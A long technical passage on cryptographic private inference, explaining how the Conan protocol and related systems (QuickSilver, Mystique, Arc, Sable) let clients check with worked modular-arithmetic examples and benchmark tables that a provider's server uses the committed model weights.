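A linear layer multiplies the weight matrix W by x. Since x is the sum of the two shares, the result splits in two:

W·x = W·x<sub>S</sub> + W·x<sub>C</sub>

The server knows W and x<sub>S</sub>, so it can compute the first product on its own, without seeing x, and prove in zero knowledge that the result is correct. Only the second product needs encryption.

This example reuses the toy weight 5 from the commit step, with its tag 14 and key 30. The client's global key D is still 17, and all values are modulo 101. Suppose the layer's input is 7, with the server holding the share 40 and the client holding 68. The correct result is 5 × 7 = 35.

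The server computes 5 × 40 = 200, which is 99 modulo 101. It commits to 99 the same way it committed to the weights. Suppose the server then holds the tag 16 and the client holds the key 50. The tag and key match because 50 + 17 × 99 = 1,733, which is 16 modulo 101.

The second product takes four steps:

1. The client encrypts 68 under its own encryption key and sends the result.
2. The server picks a random share for itself, 25, and a random tag for that share, 70.
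3. Under the encryption, the server computes 5 × 68 − 25, which is 12, and 70 − 14 × 68, which is 27. It returns both ciphertexts.
4. The client decrypts them and keeps 12 as its share. As its key for the server's share, it computes 27 + 30 × 68 + 17 × 12 = 2,271, which is 49.

The tag on the 25 is valid, because 49 + 17 × 25 = 474, which reduces to 70. Step 3 used the weight's tag and step 4 used the weight's key, and these differ by 17 × 5. The tag on the 25 is therefore valid only if the server also used a weight of 5 to compute the 12.

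To add the two products, the server adds its shares, 99 and 25, to get 23 modulo 101. The client's shares add to 12, so the total is 35. The server also adds its two tags to get 86, and the client adds its two keys to get 99. The new tag and key also match, since 99 + 17 × 23 = 490, which is 86 modulo 101.

### Checking the product that the server computes alone

Nothing so far stops the server from committing to a wrong first product. The tag 16 proves that the server committed to 99, but not that 99 is 5 × 40. Conan checks this with a relation from QuickSilver, the proof system by Yang and colleagues. It uses three authenticated values:

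| Value | Known to the server | Server's tag | Client's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 5 | 14 | 30 |
| Server's share x<sub>S</sub> | 40 | 94 | 20 |
| Claimed product v | 99 | 16 | 50 |

The client multiplies its first two keys and adds D times the third. Every key equals its tag minus D times the value, so the result can be written out in terms of the server's numbers:

K<sub>w</sub>·K<sub>x</sub> + D·K<sub>v</sub> = M<sub>w</sub>·M<sub>x</sub> − D·(w·M<sub>x</sub> + x<sub>S</sub>·M<sub>w</sub> − M<sub>v</sub>) + D²·(w·x<sub>S</sub> − v)

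The last term is zero exactly when v is the true product. Let C be the client's side, A the product of the two tags, and B the first bracket. For an honest server, A = C + D·B, which has the same form as the equation for a tag. In the example, working modulo 101, A = 14 × 94 = 3, B = 5 × 94 + 40 × 14 − 16 = 4, and C = 30 × 20 + 17 × 50 = 36. The check passes because C + D·B = 36 + 17 × 4 = 104 = 3, which equals A.

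If v is wrong, the D² term remains, and any A and B the server reports will pass only if D solves a particular quadratic equation. That equation has at most two solutions and the server has no information about D, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/p.

If a layer's weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, computing W·x<sub>S</sub> takes m·n multiplications, and the client would have to check them all. Conan reduces the number of checks to n. After the server has committed to the whole list of results, v, the client picks a random number for each row and sends the list of these numbers, a. Both parties use them to form weighted sums of the rows of W and of the entries of v. They can work out the tags and keys for these sums, a·W and a·v, without communicating. The server then only has to prove that (a·W)·x<sub>S</sub> = a·v. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the client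 checks a thousand products instead of a million, although both parties still multiply every weight's tag or key by a public number.

If a layer has the rows (5, 3) and (2, 4) and the server's shares are 40 and 10, the correct results are 230 and 120, or 28 and 19 modulo 101. If the client picks a = (7, 9), the combined row is (53, 57) and the combined result is 7 × 28 + 9 × 19 = 367, which is 64 modulo 101. The proof then covers 53 × 40 + 57 × 10 = 2,690, which is also 64 modulo 101.

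An error in v goes unnoticed only if a cancels it, which happens with probability 1/p. The server must produce v before it learns a. If it knew a = (7, 9) in advance, it could add 9 to the first result and subtract 7 from the second without changing the combined result.

The remaining n products need only one relation in total, because the server can add up its A's and B's and the client can add up its C's. Yang and colleagues proved inner products of this kind over a 61-bit field on one thread. Once the values were committed, proving the inner product of two lists of a million numbers took 43 milliseconds, and two lists of 100 million took 0.7 seconds. *JesseQ* (2025) reports performance 40% to 200% better than QuickSilver's on tasks such as inner products and matrix multiplication.

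### One equation for all layers

Every check in Conan has the same form. The server has a value and a tag, the client has a key, and the tag should equal the key plus D times the value. Because the form is the same, the client can test all layers together at the end. The client sends a random coefficient for each check, and the server multiplies its values and tags by these coefficients and adds them up into two sums. The server then adds a fresh random authenticated value to the sums, because they would otherwise reveal something about the weights. The two sums it sends back take 11 bytes in a 44-bit field, however deep the network is. The client multiplies its keys by the same coefficients, adds them up, and tests one equation.

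The choice of coefficients affects the guarantee. In the basic version of QuickSilver, the client sends one random number, and the coefficients are its successive powers. The chance that errors cancel out grows with the number of checks, and Yang and colleagues bound the total error for t multiplications at (t + 2)/p. Conan makes at least two checks per ReLU, so a network with 173,000 ReLUs needs at least 346,000 checks. In a 44-bit field, the bound could be as weak as one in 25 million, far short of the 40-bit security level that Chen and colleagues aim for.

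Their final check avoids this by drawing every coefficient independently, which keeps the chance of cancellation at 1/p. Yang and colleagues suggest that the client send a short random seed, which both parties expand into the coefficients with a hash function.

### The server evaluates the garbled circuits

Conan uses garbled circuits between the linear layers, as DELPHI does, but the client garbles and the server evaluates. Reversing the roles rules out the attack on DELPHI in which the server garbles a circuit that leaks information. The server has far fewer ways to cheat as the evaluator, because it can't guess the strings it doesn't hold. It can still enter a wrong input or misreport its result, so Conan has to check for both.

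The server gets the strings for its own share by oblivious transfer, which must also be secure against cheating. Chen and colleagues describe an attack on a common semi-honest oblivious transfer protocol. In that protocol, the receiver sends two numbers and should know the secret exponent behind only one of them. A cheating receiver computes both numbers from exponents it knows and can then read both of the sender's messages without the sender noticing. Conan uses an oblivious transfer protocol that is secure against malicious receivers.

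After evaluating the circuit, the server holds one string for each bit of the result y but doesn't know whether each string stands for 0 or 1. The next linear layer needs shares of y and a tag on the server's share. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced an efficient way to convert the strings into these shares and the tag. It assumes a malicious client and a semi-honest server, the reverse of the situation here, so in *SIMC* the client evaluates the circuit.

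For each bit, the garbler picks a random number, say 40. It encrypts 40 under the string for 0, and 40 + D = 57 under the string for 1. The evaluator can decrypt only one of the two, and it identifies which one from a pointer bit that the garbler assigns at random inside each string. The decrypted number is the evaluator's share, and the garbler's share is −40. The two shares add up to D times the bit, which is 17 if the bit is 1 and 0 if the bit is 0. Each party multiplies its shares by 1, 2, 4 and so on, according to the bit's position, and adds them up to get a share of D·y. A second pass with 1 in place of D gives the parties shares of y.

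Suppose y is 2, and these passes give the server 74 and the client 29 as shares of y, and 22 and 12 as shares of D·y. The first pair adds up to 103, which is 2 modulo 101, and the second to 34, which is 17 × 2. The server uses its 22 as the tag on its share, 74. The client computes the key 17 × 29 − 12 = 481, which is 77 modulo 101. The tag is valid because 77 + 17 × 74 = 1,335, which is 22 modulo 101. The parties have multiplied by D without multiplying inside the garbled circuit, where it would be resource-intensive.

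The strings also protect the commitment. A server that held both strings for one output bit could decrypt both numbers, subtract them to get D = 57 − 40, and then forge a tag for any weight. This is another reason the oblivious transfer has to withstand a cheating receiver.

The same method shows whether the server entered its true share. The circuit outputs strings for the bits of its input as well as its result, and the parties convert these into a second tag and key for the server's share. If the server entered the share it already had a tag for, the difference between the two tags equals the difference between the two keys. If it entered 65 instead of 61, these differences would be 17 × 4 = 68 apart, and the server can't correct for this without knowing D. This comparison goes into the final equation with the other checks.

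Chen and colleagues reduced the communication in SIMC's design. SIMC sends two ciphertexts per bit, while Conan derives the random number from one of the two strings, so the server can compute one of the messages itself and the client only needs to send the other. For 44-bit values and the three conversions each ReLU needs, this reduces the traffic from about 1.5 kilobytes to 0.7.

Conan's other saving is in the test for negative numbers. SIMC compares a number with half of the prime, whereas Conan checks only its first binary digit. Modulo 101, numbers have seven binary digits, and −2 is 99, or 1100011, which starts with a 1 and is correctly read as negative. But −40 is 61, or 0111101, and would be misread as positive. The shortcut is safe only if the network's values stay small compared with the prime, which they usually do in a 44-bit field.

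SIMC's conversion doesn't work with every improvement to garbled circuits, as Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) warn in *CRISP*. Some improvements remove the pointer bits, so the evaluator can't tell which ciphertext to open. With reusable circuits, the pointer bits can reveal the network's internal values after several queries. Fang and colleagues used such values to recover the weights of a fully connected layer by linear regression, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. Conan relies on the same pointer bits, but the server is the evaluator, so reusing a circuit could expose the client's data. The client should therefore garble a new circuit for every query.

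### A swap in the second layer

Suppose the weight of 5 is in a network's second layer, and the server wants to use 6 instead. For the input 7, the layer should then output 42 instead of 35. To get 42, the server has to use 6 in both products. If it used 6 only for its own share, the result would be 6 × 40 + 5 × 68 = 580, or 75 modulo 101, which neither model would output.

For the first product, the server computes 6 × 40 = 240, or 38, and commits to it. Its tag is still 16, and the client's key is now 77. The tag is valid for 38, so the client can't detect a problem from this step alone. But in the product check, C is 30 × 20 + 17 × 77 = 1,909, or 91. For the equation to hold, A must be 91 + 17 × 4 = 159, or 58, but the server's A is 3, so the check fails.

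For the second product, the client decrypts 80 instead of 12, and the same 27 as before. Its key for the server's share is 27 + 30 × 68 + 17 × 80 = 3,427, or 94. The tag on the 25 should then be 94 + 17 × 25 = 519, or 14, but the server's tag is 70. The difference is 17 × 68, the product of two numbers that the server doesn't know. The server could make its tag valid again by changing its share to cancel the extra 68, but that would restore the result for a weight of 5.

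The shares add up to 42 modulo 101, since the server has 38 + 25 = 63 and the client has 80. In a semi-honest protocol, the client would accept this value. In Conan, both errors enter the final equation, and the client stops without an answer.

At full size, a wrong first product can go undetected in three ways. The random list a can cancel the error, with probability 1/p. The coefficients of the final equation can cancel it, also with probability 1/p. Or D can be one of the two solutions of the quadratic equation, with probability 2/p. The total is at most 4/p, or less than one in two trillion for a 44-bit prime. If the final equation fails, the client can't tell from it which layer was wrong, or whether the cause was a swap or a faulty computer on the server's side.

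### Speed and traffic

Chen and colleagues tested Conan on two small image classifiers, a 2-layer network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a 7-layer network for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes). They ran it on Amazon cloud machines with a single thread and a 40-bit statistical security level, using the same 44-bit prime and two simulated network settings as for the commitment. The figures below are for one image and exclude the one-time commitment and accuracy proof.

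| | MNIST: data | MNIST: time (fast / slow network) | CIFAR-10: data | CIFAR-10: time (fast / slow network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | 39.0 MB | 6.44 s / 8.35 s | 107.8 MB | 30.57 s / 35.44 s |
| Non-linear layers | 83.9 MB | 1.07 s / 3.09 s | 1,402.3 MB | 12.97 s / 40.27 s |
| Total | 122.9 MB | 7.51 s / 11.44 s | 1,510.1 MB | 43.54 s / 75.71 s |

The non-linear layers account for 68% of the traffic on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. Each ReLU in the CIFAR-10 network requires roughly 8 kilobytes of traffic, most of it for the garbled circuit and the oblivious transfers. On the fast network, the linear layers take longer than the non-linear ones because of the homomorphic encryption. Sending the 1,510 megabytes for CIFAR-10 takes about 32 seconds longer on the slow network than on the fast one, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the two CIFAR-10 times. At 100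 megabits per second, a common home broadband speed, sending the data for one small photograph would take two minutes.

Much of this work can happen before the client has a query. The parties can prepare the garbled circuits and run the encrypted products on random numbers, which they later adjust to the real input. On the fast network, this cuts the wait for a CIFAR-10 answer from 43.54 to 7.86 seconds, and traffic during the query falls to 236 megabytes. But the preparation takes another 46 seconds and 2,790 megabytes, so the total traffic doubles.

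Newer designs could make the non-linear layers more efficient. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the garbled circuit only to compute the sign of a number and does the multiplication outside it, which makes the circuit about two thirds smaller. Fang and colleagues replace garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function rather than a number into two parts, and report up to 94% less communication than SIMC for a whole inference. Both systems protect the server against malicious clients, so Conan would have to reverse the roles to use them. Function secret sharing also needs a trustworthy setup, either from a third party or from another actively secure protocol.

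Chen and colleagues compare Conan with Overdrive, a protocol of the SPDZ family. On the fast network, Conan was 16.5 times faster on MNIST and 67.4 times faster on CIFAR-10. It used 72 times less communication on MNIST and 164 times less on CIFAR-10. These ratios imply that Overdrive needed about 49 minutes and 247 gigabytes for one CIFAR-10 image.

The comparison is rough. Overdrive ran on eight threads and Conan on one, which favours Overdrive. Chen and colleagues took Overdrive's times from a graph in the paper on Muse, an earlier inference system, so the machines and software may have differed. Overdrive also protects both parties against cheating, while Conan protects only the client, so part of the gap comes from Overdrive's stronger guarantee. A semi-honest version of Conan would have been a useful second baseline, because it would show how much overhead the tags and checks add, but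 Chen and colleagues give no figures for one.

They say they chose Overdrive because no provably secure protocol existed for inference against malicious servers. At least one earlier system, *VerifyML* (2022), had a similar aim. It uses secure two-party computation against a malicious model holder, but it does so to check how fair a model is.

### If the client cheats

The assumption that the client is semi-honest protects the provider, whose weights are at risk if a client cheats. The client doesn't need this assumption to be sure that the server used the committed weights, since it only has to trust itself.

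A malicious client could garble a circuit that ignores its input and always outputs 1. If the next layer is the last one and has a single weight of 5, the client's answer is 5, so it learns the weight. If that layer has several inputs, the client could set one to 1 and the rest to 0, and learn all the weights attached to that input with a single query. The server would see only random strings, as it would with an honest client. No check would fail, because the client holds all the keys and runs all the checks.

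Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on semi-honest protocols. According to Xu and colleagues, *Muse* showed that a malicious client can completely reconstruct a model's parameters, using far fewer queries than the best attacks that rely only on the model's answers. Conan, like other private-inference protocols, doesn't try to prevent attacks that rely only on the answers.

Muse, SIMC and CRISP assume that clients may be malicious but the server is semi-honest, which is the opposite of Conan's assumption. Fang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the server wants to keep its reputation, while clients come from many different sources. That reasoning is weak for a provider who swaps models, since the swap is hard to detect and harms the provider's reputation only if someone notices. Their point about clients is good, though. A provider might trust a few hospitals under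 contract to garble correctly, but it has no such grounds for trust if its service is open to anybody.

Protection against both parties would require several changes to Conan. The server would need evidence that the client garbled the right circuit, which *Toward Malicious Constant-Rate 2PC via Arithmetic Garbling* identifies as the main difficulty in making such protocols actively secure. The paper also shows that in one scheme that garbles arithmetic directly, even if the circuit is correct, either party can choose an input that makes the computation overflow and leak information about the other party's input. For Boolean circuits, a known solution is authenticated garbling, which lets the evaluator detect wrong gates. *MPC MINIons*, a suite of protocols that tolerate cheating by all parties but one, uses authenticated garbling as a building block.

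The client's shares would also need tags, under a key that the client doesn't know. Chen and colleagues note that fully malicious protocols therefore split D between the parties. Neither party could then run the checks alone, whereas Conan's client does. The client would also have to prove that its ciphertexts are well formed. CRISP already requires clients to attach a zero-knowledge proof that they know what they encrypted.

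Multiplication would also take more resources. In protocols such as Overdrive, the parties prepare random triples A, B and A·B in advance, as shares with tags. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − A and y − B, which look random, and use them to compute shares of x·y from the triple. Producing the triples requires oblivious transfers, or homomorphic encryption with zero-knowledge proofs. Chen and colleagues considered triples for Conan and rejected them as too resource-intensive, even though a client who knows D could skip some steps.

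Muse's results also indicate how much overhead two-sided protection adds. Because Muse assumes a semi-honest server, it runs 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier inference protocols that defend against malicious clients, with 2 to 3.6 times less communication.

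## Linking each client's session to one published commitment

Because Conan's tags are client-specific, a provider can commit to version 3 with an auditor and to version 2 with the clinic. Cryptographers call this equivocation, which means giving different parties different values while presenting them as the same one.

Equivocation can do more harm than a worse answer. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a server. *NOMAI* (2026) cites earlier work in which a server that sends out inconsistent weights can recover one participant's update, even when a cryptographic protocol is supposed to reveal only the sum of the updates. To defend against this, the groups that receive the weights compare their copies before training starts. They hold the weights as secret shares, subtract one copy from another, multiply the differences by random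 coefficients, and check that the results sum to zero.

This comparison requires all the groups to take part in the same round. A clinic and an auditor may connect months apart, so they need a fixed value to compare against. The provider can compute one short commitment from the weights and publish it. The server could still use other weights, so in each session it must also prove that the weights it entered match the commitment. Because the commitment is binding, a server that enters different weights for the two clients can't prove that both sets match, and at least one client will stop.

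Some zero-knowledge proofs of inference, such as those in *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024), open a published commitment again for each answer. A client using Conan would need to link its session to the commitment only once per model, because Conan's tags carry that link into every later query.

### Three ways to check the weights

The most direct check recomputes the published hash inside the secure computation. *A New Paradigm for Efficient and Scalable Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Weng, 2024) counts 22,573 AND gates for one call of SHA-256, which commits 256 bits of data. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would need 500 million calls, or about 11 trillion gates. The published hash stays tiny, but recomputing it is slow because hash functions consist largely of non-linear steps, the slowest part of a secure computation.

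Pedersen commitments avoid most of that work because they allow arithmetic on the committed values. With the small numbers of the Schnorr example, the commitment to a weight w with a random number r is 2<sup>w</sup> × 3<sup>r</sup> modulo 23. The weights 5 and 3, with the random numbers 2 and 4, have the commitments 12 and 4. Their product is 48, which is 2 modulo 23. This is also the commitment to 5 + 3 = 8 with the random number 2 + 4 = 6. Anyone can therefore combine commitments to single weights into a commitment to a weighted sum of those weights.

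To check a session, the parties draw random coefficients. The secure computation multiplies each weight the server entered by its coefficient, adds the results, and outputs a single commitment to the sum. The client compares this with the same combination of the published commitments. However, the provider has to publish a commitment for every weight. At 32 bytes each, a common size for points on an elliptic curve, the commitments for a model with 8 billion weights take up 256 gigabytes.

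A polynomial commitment needs only one short value for the whole model. The provider commits to a polynomial whose coefficients are the weights. For example, weights of 5 and 3 give g(z) = 5z + 3z². The provider can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point and prove that this value is correct, without revealing the coefficients.

In the widely used KZG scheme, named after its inventors' initials, the owner proves that g(10) = 350 by dividing g(z) − 350 by z − 10. The division leaves no remainder, because 3z² + 5z − 350 = (z − 10)(3z + 35). Any value other than 350 would leave a remainder. The owner sends a commitment to the quotient, 3z + 35, and the verifier checks the multiplication at a secret point, which the scheme's public parameters contain only in encoded form.

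Anyone who knows the secret point can forge proofs, so clients shouldn't accept parameters that the provider generated alone. The parameters also include one curve point per coefficient. On the curve that Lycklama and colleagues use for Arc, each point takes 48 bytes, so the parameters for 8 billion weights would take up 384 gigabytes. Only the provider has to store them all, since a verifier needs just a handful of points, however large the model is.

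### The random-point test

Suppose the provider publishes a commitment to the weights (5, 3) but enters (1, 4) in the clinic's session. The entered weights define a second polynomial, z + 4z². If the parties evaluate both at the random point 10, they get 350 and 410, which are 47 and 6 modulo 101. The values differ, so the client stops.

The test misses the swap only at points where the two polynomials agree. Their difference is 4z − z² = z(4 − z), which is zero only at 0 and 4, so the test would miss the swap at 2 of the 101 possible points. In general, the difference between two distinct polynomials built from N weights is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most N, so it has at most N roots in a field F. The test therefore misses a swap with probability at most N/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

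The parties must draw the point after the server has fixed both the published commitment and the weights for the session. If the server knew the point would be 4, it could enter (1, 4) without being caught, since both polynomials equal 68 there. With a large model, it could make any changes it liked and then adjust one spare weight so that the changes cancel out at the known point.

Eight billion is about 2<sup>33</sup>. In Conan's 44-bit field, the bound is therefore about 2<sup>−11</sup>, or one in 2,000, which is far weaker than the 2<sup>−40</sup> that Chen and colleagues aim for. The guarantee has to cover a server that picks its weights to agree at as many points as possible, even though two unrelated models would usually agree at very few. The parties could repeat the test at four independent points, which lowers the bound to 2<sup>−44</sup>. Alternatively, they could draw one point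 from an extension field whose elements are pairs of 44-bit numbers. With 88 bits, the bound is 2<sup>−55</sup>. In a 255-bit field, which is typical for KZG, it is 2<sup>−222</sup>.

Conan's tags suit this test because the polynomial's value is a sum of weights times public numbers, so both parties can compute its tag and key without communicating. But the two evaluations must use the same modulus. The number 350 is 47 modulo 101 and 5 modulo 23, and comparing these remainders doesn't show whether the weights match. To check 44-bit tags against a KZG commitment, a client therefore needs the weights converted to KZG's larger field, with a proof that the conversion is correct. Using the larger field for the whole session would avoid the conversion but increase the one-time commitment traffic for 8 billion weights from 44 to about 256 gigabytes.

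### Arc and models shared among several servers

Arc, the auditing framework, uses the random-point test. In its private-inference setting, the model's owner and the client both split their data into shares and give them to a group of servers, which compute the answer together. The steps that link a session to the published commitment are:

1. The client sends the servers the commitment of the model it wants. They stop if the owner's commitment is different.
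2. The owner enters the weights as secret shares. It also enters a random number, the mask, and sends the servers a commitment to it.
3. The servers jointly draw a random point.
4. Each server computes its share of the polynomial's value at that point, plus the mask. The servers then combine their shares and reveal the total.
5. The owner proves that the published commitment and the mask's commitment, added together, have this value at this point. Every server checks the proof.

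Without the mask, the servers would learn one equation about the weights from each check. The owner can't use the mask to cheat, because committing to one mask and entering another only adds a constant term to the difference polynomial, which still has at most N roots.

Step 1 prevents equivocation, because two clients who name the same commitment get the same model. After the inference, the servers jointly sign a receipt containing commitments to the model, the query and the answer, and the owner signs it too. The client can use this receipt as evidence in a later audit. Other people can check it, unlike a Conan client's keys and tags.

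The client has to trust the servers for all this. Lycklama and colleagues assume at least one server is honest, and the three-server protocols they measured require two honest servers. In those protocols, any two servers that pooled their shares could read the query. If the provider rents all three machines, the client has little reason to trust them.

Lycklama and colleagues compared their check with SHA3-256 computed inside the protocol and with Pedersen commitments to each number. The table gives the size of a client's receipt and the time each method added to private training with semi-honest servers on a fast local network. Some of the larger figures for the two alternatives are extrapolations.

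| | Polynomial commitment | SHA3-256 | Pedersen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 3.9 million weights: added to 15 hours of training | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| Language model, 85 million weights: added to 5.4 days of training | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |
| Receipt for one prediction | 720 bytes | 608 bytes | 5 GB (classifier), 11 GB (language model) |

The Pedersen times are longer than they would be for a provider that already has its model. Most of that time is spent computing a commitment to every new weight inside the protocol, which is necessary because no single server may see the weights. A provider that knows its own weights can compute the commitments on an ordinary computer, but the storage problem would remain.

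For a single inference, even Arc's check takes at least ten times as long as the inference, adding between a few seconds and a few minutes. Hashing with SHA3-256 would add more than thirty hours to one image classification on the slower of the two networks that Lycklama and colleagues simulated.

Between 35% and 66% of Arc's overhead comes from converting the shares to the larger field, which requires splitting every weight into bits and reassembling it. With actively secure servers, this conversion took 25 seconds for the image classifier's 3.9 million weights. The time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so 8 billion would take about 14 hours. Servers can store the shares after one successful check and reuse them, so they need to do the conversion only once per model, not for every query.

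*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) also spreads the computation over several servers but uses homomorphic commitments to check the servers themselves. Each server holds commitments to the others' shares and updates them at each layer by applying the same sums that the layer applies to the shares. When a server reveals its share of a result, the others can check it against their updated commitments. Commitments can be updated this way for sums but not for functions such as ReLU, so the method suits linear models.

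### Mystique's conversion for two parties

A single server knows all the weights, so it can prove in zero knowledge that they match the published commitment. *Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a commitment that makes this proof much smaller than a proof that the whole model hashes to a published value.

The provider generates a secret key and splits the model into numbered blocks. It encrypts each block by adding a random-looking mask, which a pseudorandom function computes from the key and the block number. If the block is the weight 5 and the mask is 60, the encrypted block is 65. The provider then hashes each encrypted block and builds a Merkle tree by hashing these hashes together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. It publishes the root and a salted hash of the key, which total 64 bytes.

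To link a client's session to these 64 bytes, the parties do the following:

1. The server sends the encrypted blocks, and the client checks them against the root on its own computer.
2. The server commits to the bits of its key with tags that only this client can check, and proves that the key matches the published hash.
3. For each block, the server proves in zero knowledge that it computed the mask correctly from the key. Both parties then subtract the authenticated mask from the public encrypted block, which leaves a tag on 65 − 60 = 5.

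The client never sees the 60 or the 5. Almost all the hashing now happens outside the proof, on encrypted data, where it takes very little time. The proof contains only one hash, of the key, and one call to the pseudorandom function per block. For this function, Weng and colleagues use LowMC, a cipher designed to need few AND gates.

According to Weng, converting each 64-bit block takes 55 microseconds, compared with 395 using SHA-256, and requires about one eleventh as much communication. Converting ResNet-101, a 170-megabyte image classifier, takes 1,169 seconds, about two thirds of the 28 minutes needed to prove a single classification by the committed model. At the same speed, converting 8 billion 16-bit weights would take around 31 hours for each client.

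Mystique's proofs are for queries that the server can see. But the conversion produces the kind of tags that Conan uses, so it could replace Conan's commit step. LowMC works on bits, so the parties would also have to turn the authenticated bits into authenticated numbers modulo p, and Mystique includes a protocol for that.

A provider may instead object to giving every client an encrypted copy of the entire model, because anyone who steals the short key can decrypt all those copies. The provider has to guard the key as carefully as the weights for as long as the model is worth stealing.

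### Faster links since 2025

*Committed Vector Oblivious Linear Evaluation and Its Applications* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that makes this link 28 times more efficient than Mystique's. A party commits to a list of numbers once and can then create VOLE tags on that list with any number of other parties. The commitment relies on the same assumption about noisy linear equations as VOLE itself, so its structure fits the tags and the server doesn't need a general-purpose proof. If that ratio held for 8 billion weights, the link would take a little over one hour instead of 31.

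The paper's test case is private set intersection, in which a server and a client find the entries their private lists share. A server could also equivocate here by using different lists for different clients. The new protocol ensures that the server uses the same list every time, and it needs 35 times less communication than the best earlier protocol with similar security.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, combined this tool with an actively secure protocol for data markets. Before paying for a seller's dataset, a buyer wants to know how much it would improve the buyer's model. The commitment ensures that the seller delivers the same dataset that was valued. They report that the check is three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier ones. Their protocol relies on a third-party dealer that prepares random values in advance and must not collude with either side. The seller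 commits to a dataset here, but a provider could commit to a model in the same way.

Another way to save time is to hide less of the model. *PrivaDE* (2025) divides a model into three blocks and uses a two-party protocol only for the first. The owner enters that block's weights into the protocol, and the other party receives the block's output. The owner reveals the second block's weights to the other party, which computes that block and proves it did so correctly. The owner then runs the last block and proves that the result is correct without revealing that block's weights.

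### Publishing the value

A published commitment prevents equivocation only if all clients see the same one. A provider that posts it on its own website could show the auditor one value and the clinic another. Weng suggests posting it on well-established websites or a blockchain. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a trusted registrar receives the architecture and weights before any query, checks their structure and numeric limits, and publishes an identifier for the model. That design is for public models. A provider with a private model would have to either show the registrar its weights or ask the registrar to register a commitment to weights the registrar hasn't seen.

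A public log requires less trust in its operator. The operator only adds entries, arranges them in a Merkle tree, and signs the root. Clients compare the signed roots they have received, and if the operator has shown two clients different histories, the two signatures prove it. Web browsers already rely on logs like this, called Certificate Transparency logs, to expose fraudulent website certificates. Two clients who know each other could also compare the 64 bytes over the phone, without a log.

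Each new version of a model needs a new entry. The entry should state the version, the architecture and the fixed-point encoding, since the commitment covers the integer model. Clients should also ask for a particular entry, as they do in Arc. A client that accepts whichever entry is newest lets the provider change the model between two queries, although everybody could see the change.

With Mystique's commitment, a provider that updates its model needs a new key. Keeping the old key and replacing only the blocks that changed would save work, but it would leak information about the weights. For example, if a weight goes from 5 to 6 under the same mask of 60, the encrypted block goes from 65 to 66, and every client can see that the weight rose by 1.

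The published commitment to a private model also needs a salt or other randomness to stop people from testing guesses about the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* defines a model commitment as a deterministic digest, which lacks this protection. A competitor who suspected that a "proprietary" model was really a free one under a new name could hash the free model and compare the digests. Someone offered a stolen copy could confirm that it was genuine before paying. Both attacks are possible even though billions of weights make it infeasible to try every possible model.

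The provider must use the same salt for every client. If it published a separately salted value for each client, the values would look unrelated even when the weights were the same, so clients could not compare them to check that they were all getting the same model. If the advertised model is openly available, the provider can omit or reveal the salt so that any client can download the weights, encode them in the stated way, and recompute the commitment.

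## Whether the committed model is the advertised one

A provider can log a commitment to version 2 under the name "version 3". Every client then gets the same weights, and every session passes the check against the log. Binding stops the provider from changing the committed weights later, but it doesn't ensure that they are good or correctly named. To verify the name, someone has to compare the committed weights with something outside the protocol: a released copy of the model, its test results, or the data and procedure used to train it.

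### Open weights

If the developer has released the weights, clients can check the logged commitment by recomputing it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) relies on this check in a proof system for open language models. A registry publishes the commitment with the model's release, and nobody has to trust the registry because anyone can repeat the calculation. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a small clinic could leave the download and the check to an auditor.

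The comparison works only if everyone encodes the weights the same way. In the toy layer, a factor of 4 turned the weight 0.75 into 3. A factor of 8 would turn it into 6, so one released model can have many legitimate commitments. The registry's entry therefore has to come with the program that converts the released weights, and that program must give the same result on every computer.

The model's output also depends on constants outside the committed weights. The toy layer divided its result by 4 to get back to a single scaling factor, and a server that could make it divide by 8 instead would halve the output without changing any weight. Sable's registry therefore also publishes a hash of all these constants, including the shifts that perform such divisions and the tables that replace functions such as the exponential. Solberg warns that clients must never take the commitment or this hash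 from the server, because a server that supplies the hash can choose the tables.

FlashProve, the proof system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), shows two things that can make a commitment harder to recompute. According to Solberg, its commitment hides the weights, so a client would also need the randomness used to create it. FlashProve was also tested on a third party's 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, so a client starting from Meta's original weights would get different numbers unless it repeated the third party's conversion.

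### What the encoding changes

A matching commitment covers only the integer model, which doesn't always give the same answers as the original.

Developers usually release language models in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Proofs avoid floating-point arithmetic because every operation needs its own rounding checks. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the linear layers in one block of Qwen2.5-14B for one token would take 33.87 hours in floating point, while it took 95 seconds in integers. Floating-point results can also change with the order in which a chip adds numbers, but a proof needs one correct result. Song (2026) nevertheless commits to the floating-point weights in *FlashProve-Next*, arguing that an integer version "is not what runs" on the provider's machines.

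Solberg measured how far Sable's integer models differ from the originals. The table also includes two common 8-bit versions of one model, FP8 (floating point) and INT8 (integer). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text, so lower is better. Agreement is the share of positions in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where a version's most likely next token matches the original's. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

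| Model | Version | Perplexity vs original | Agreement | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | INT8 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Sable's integer model | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
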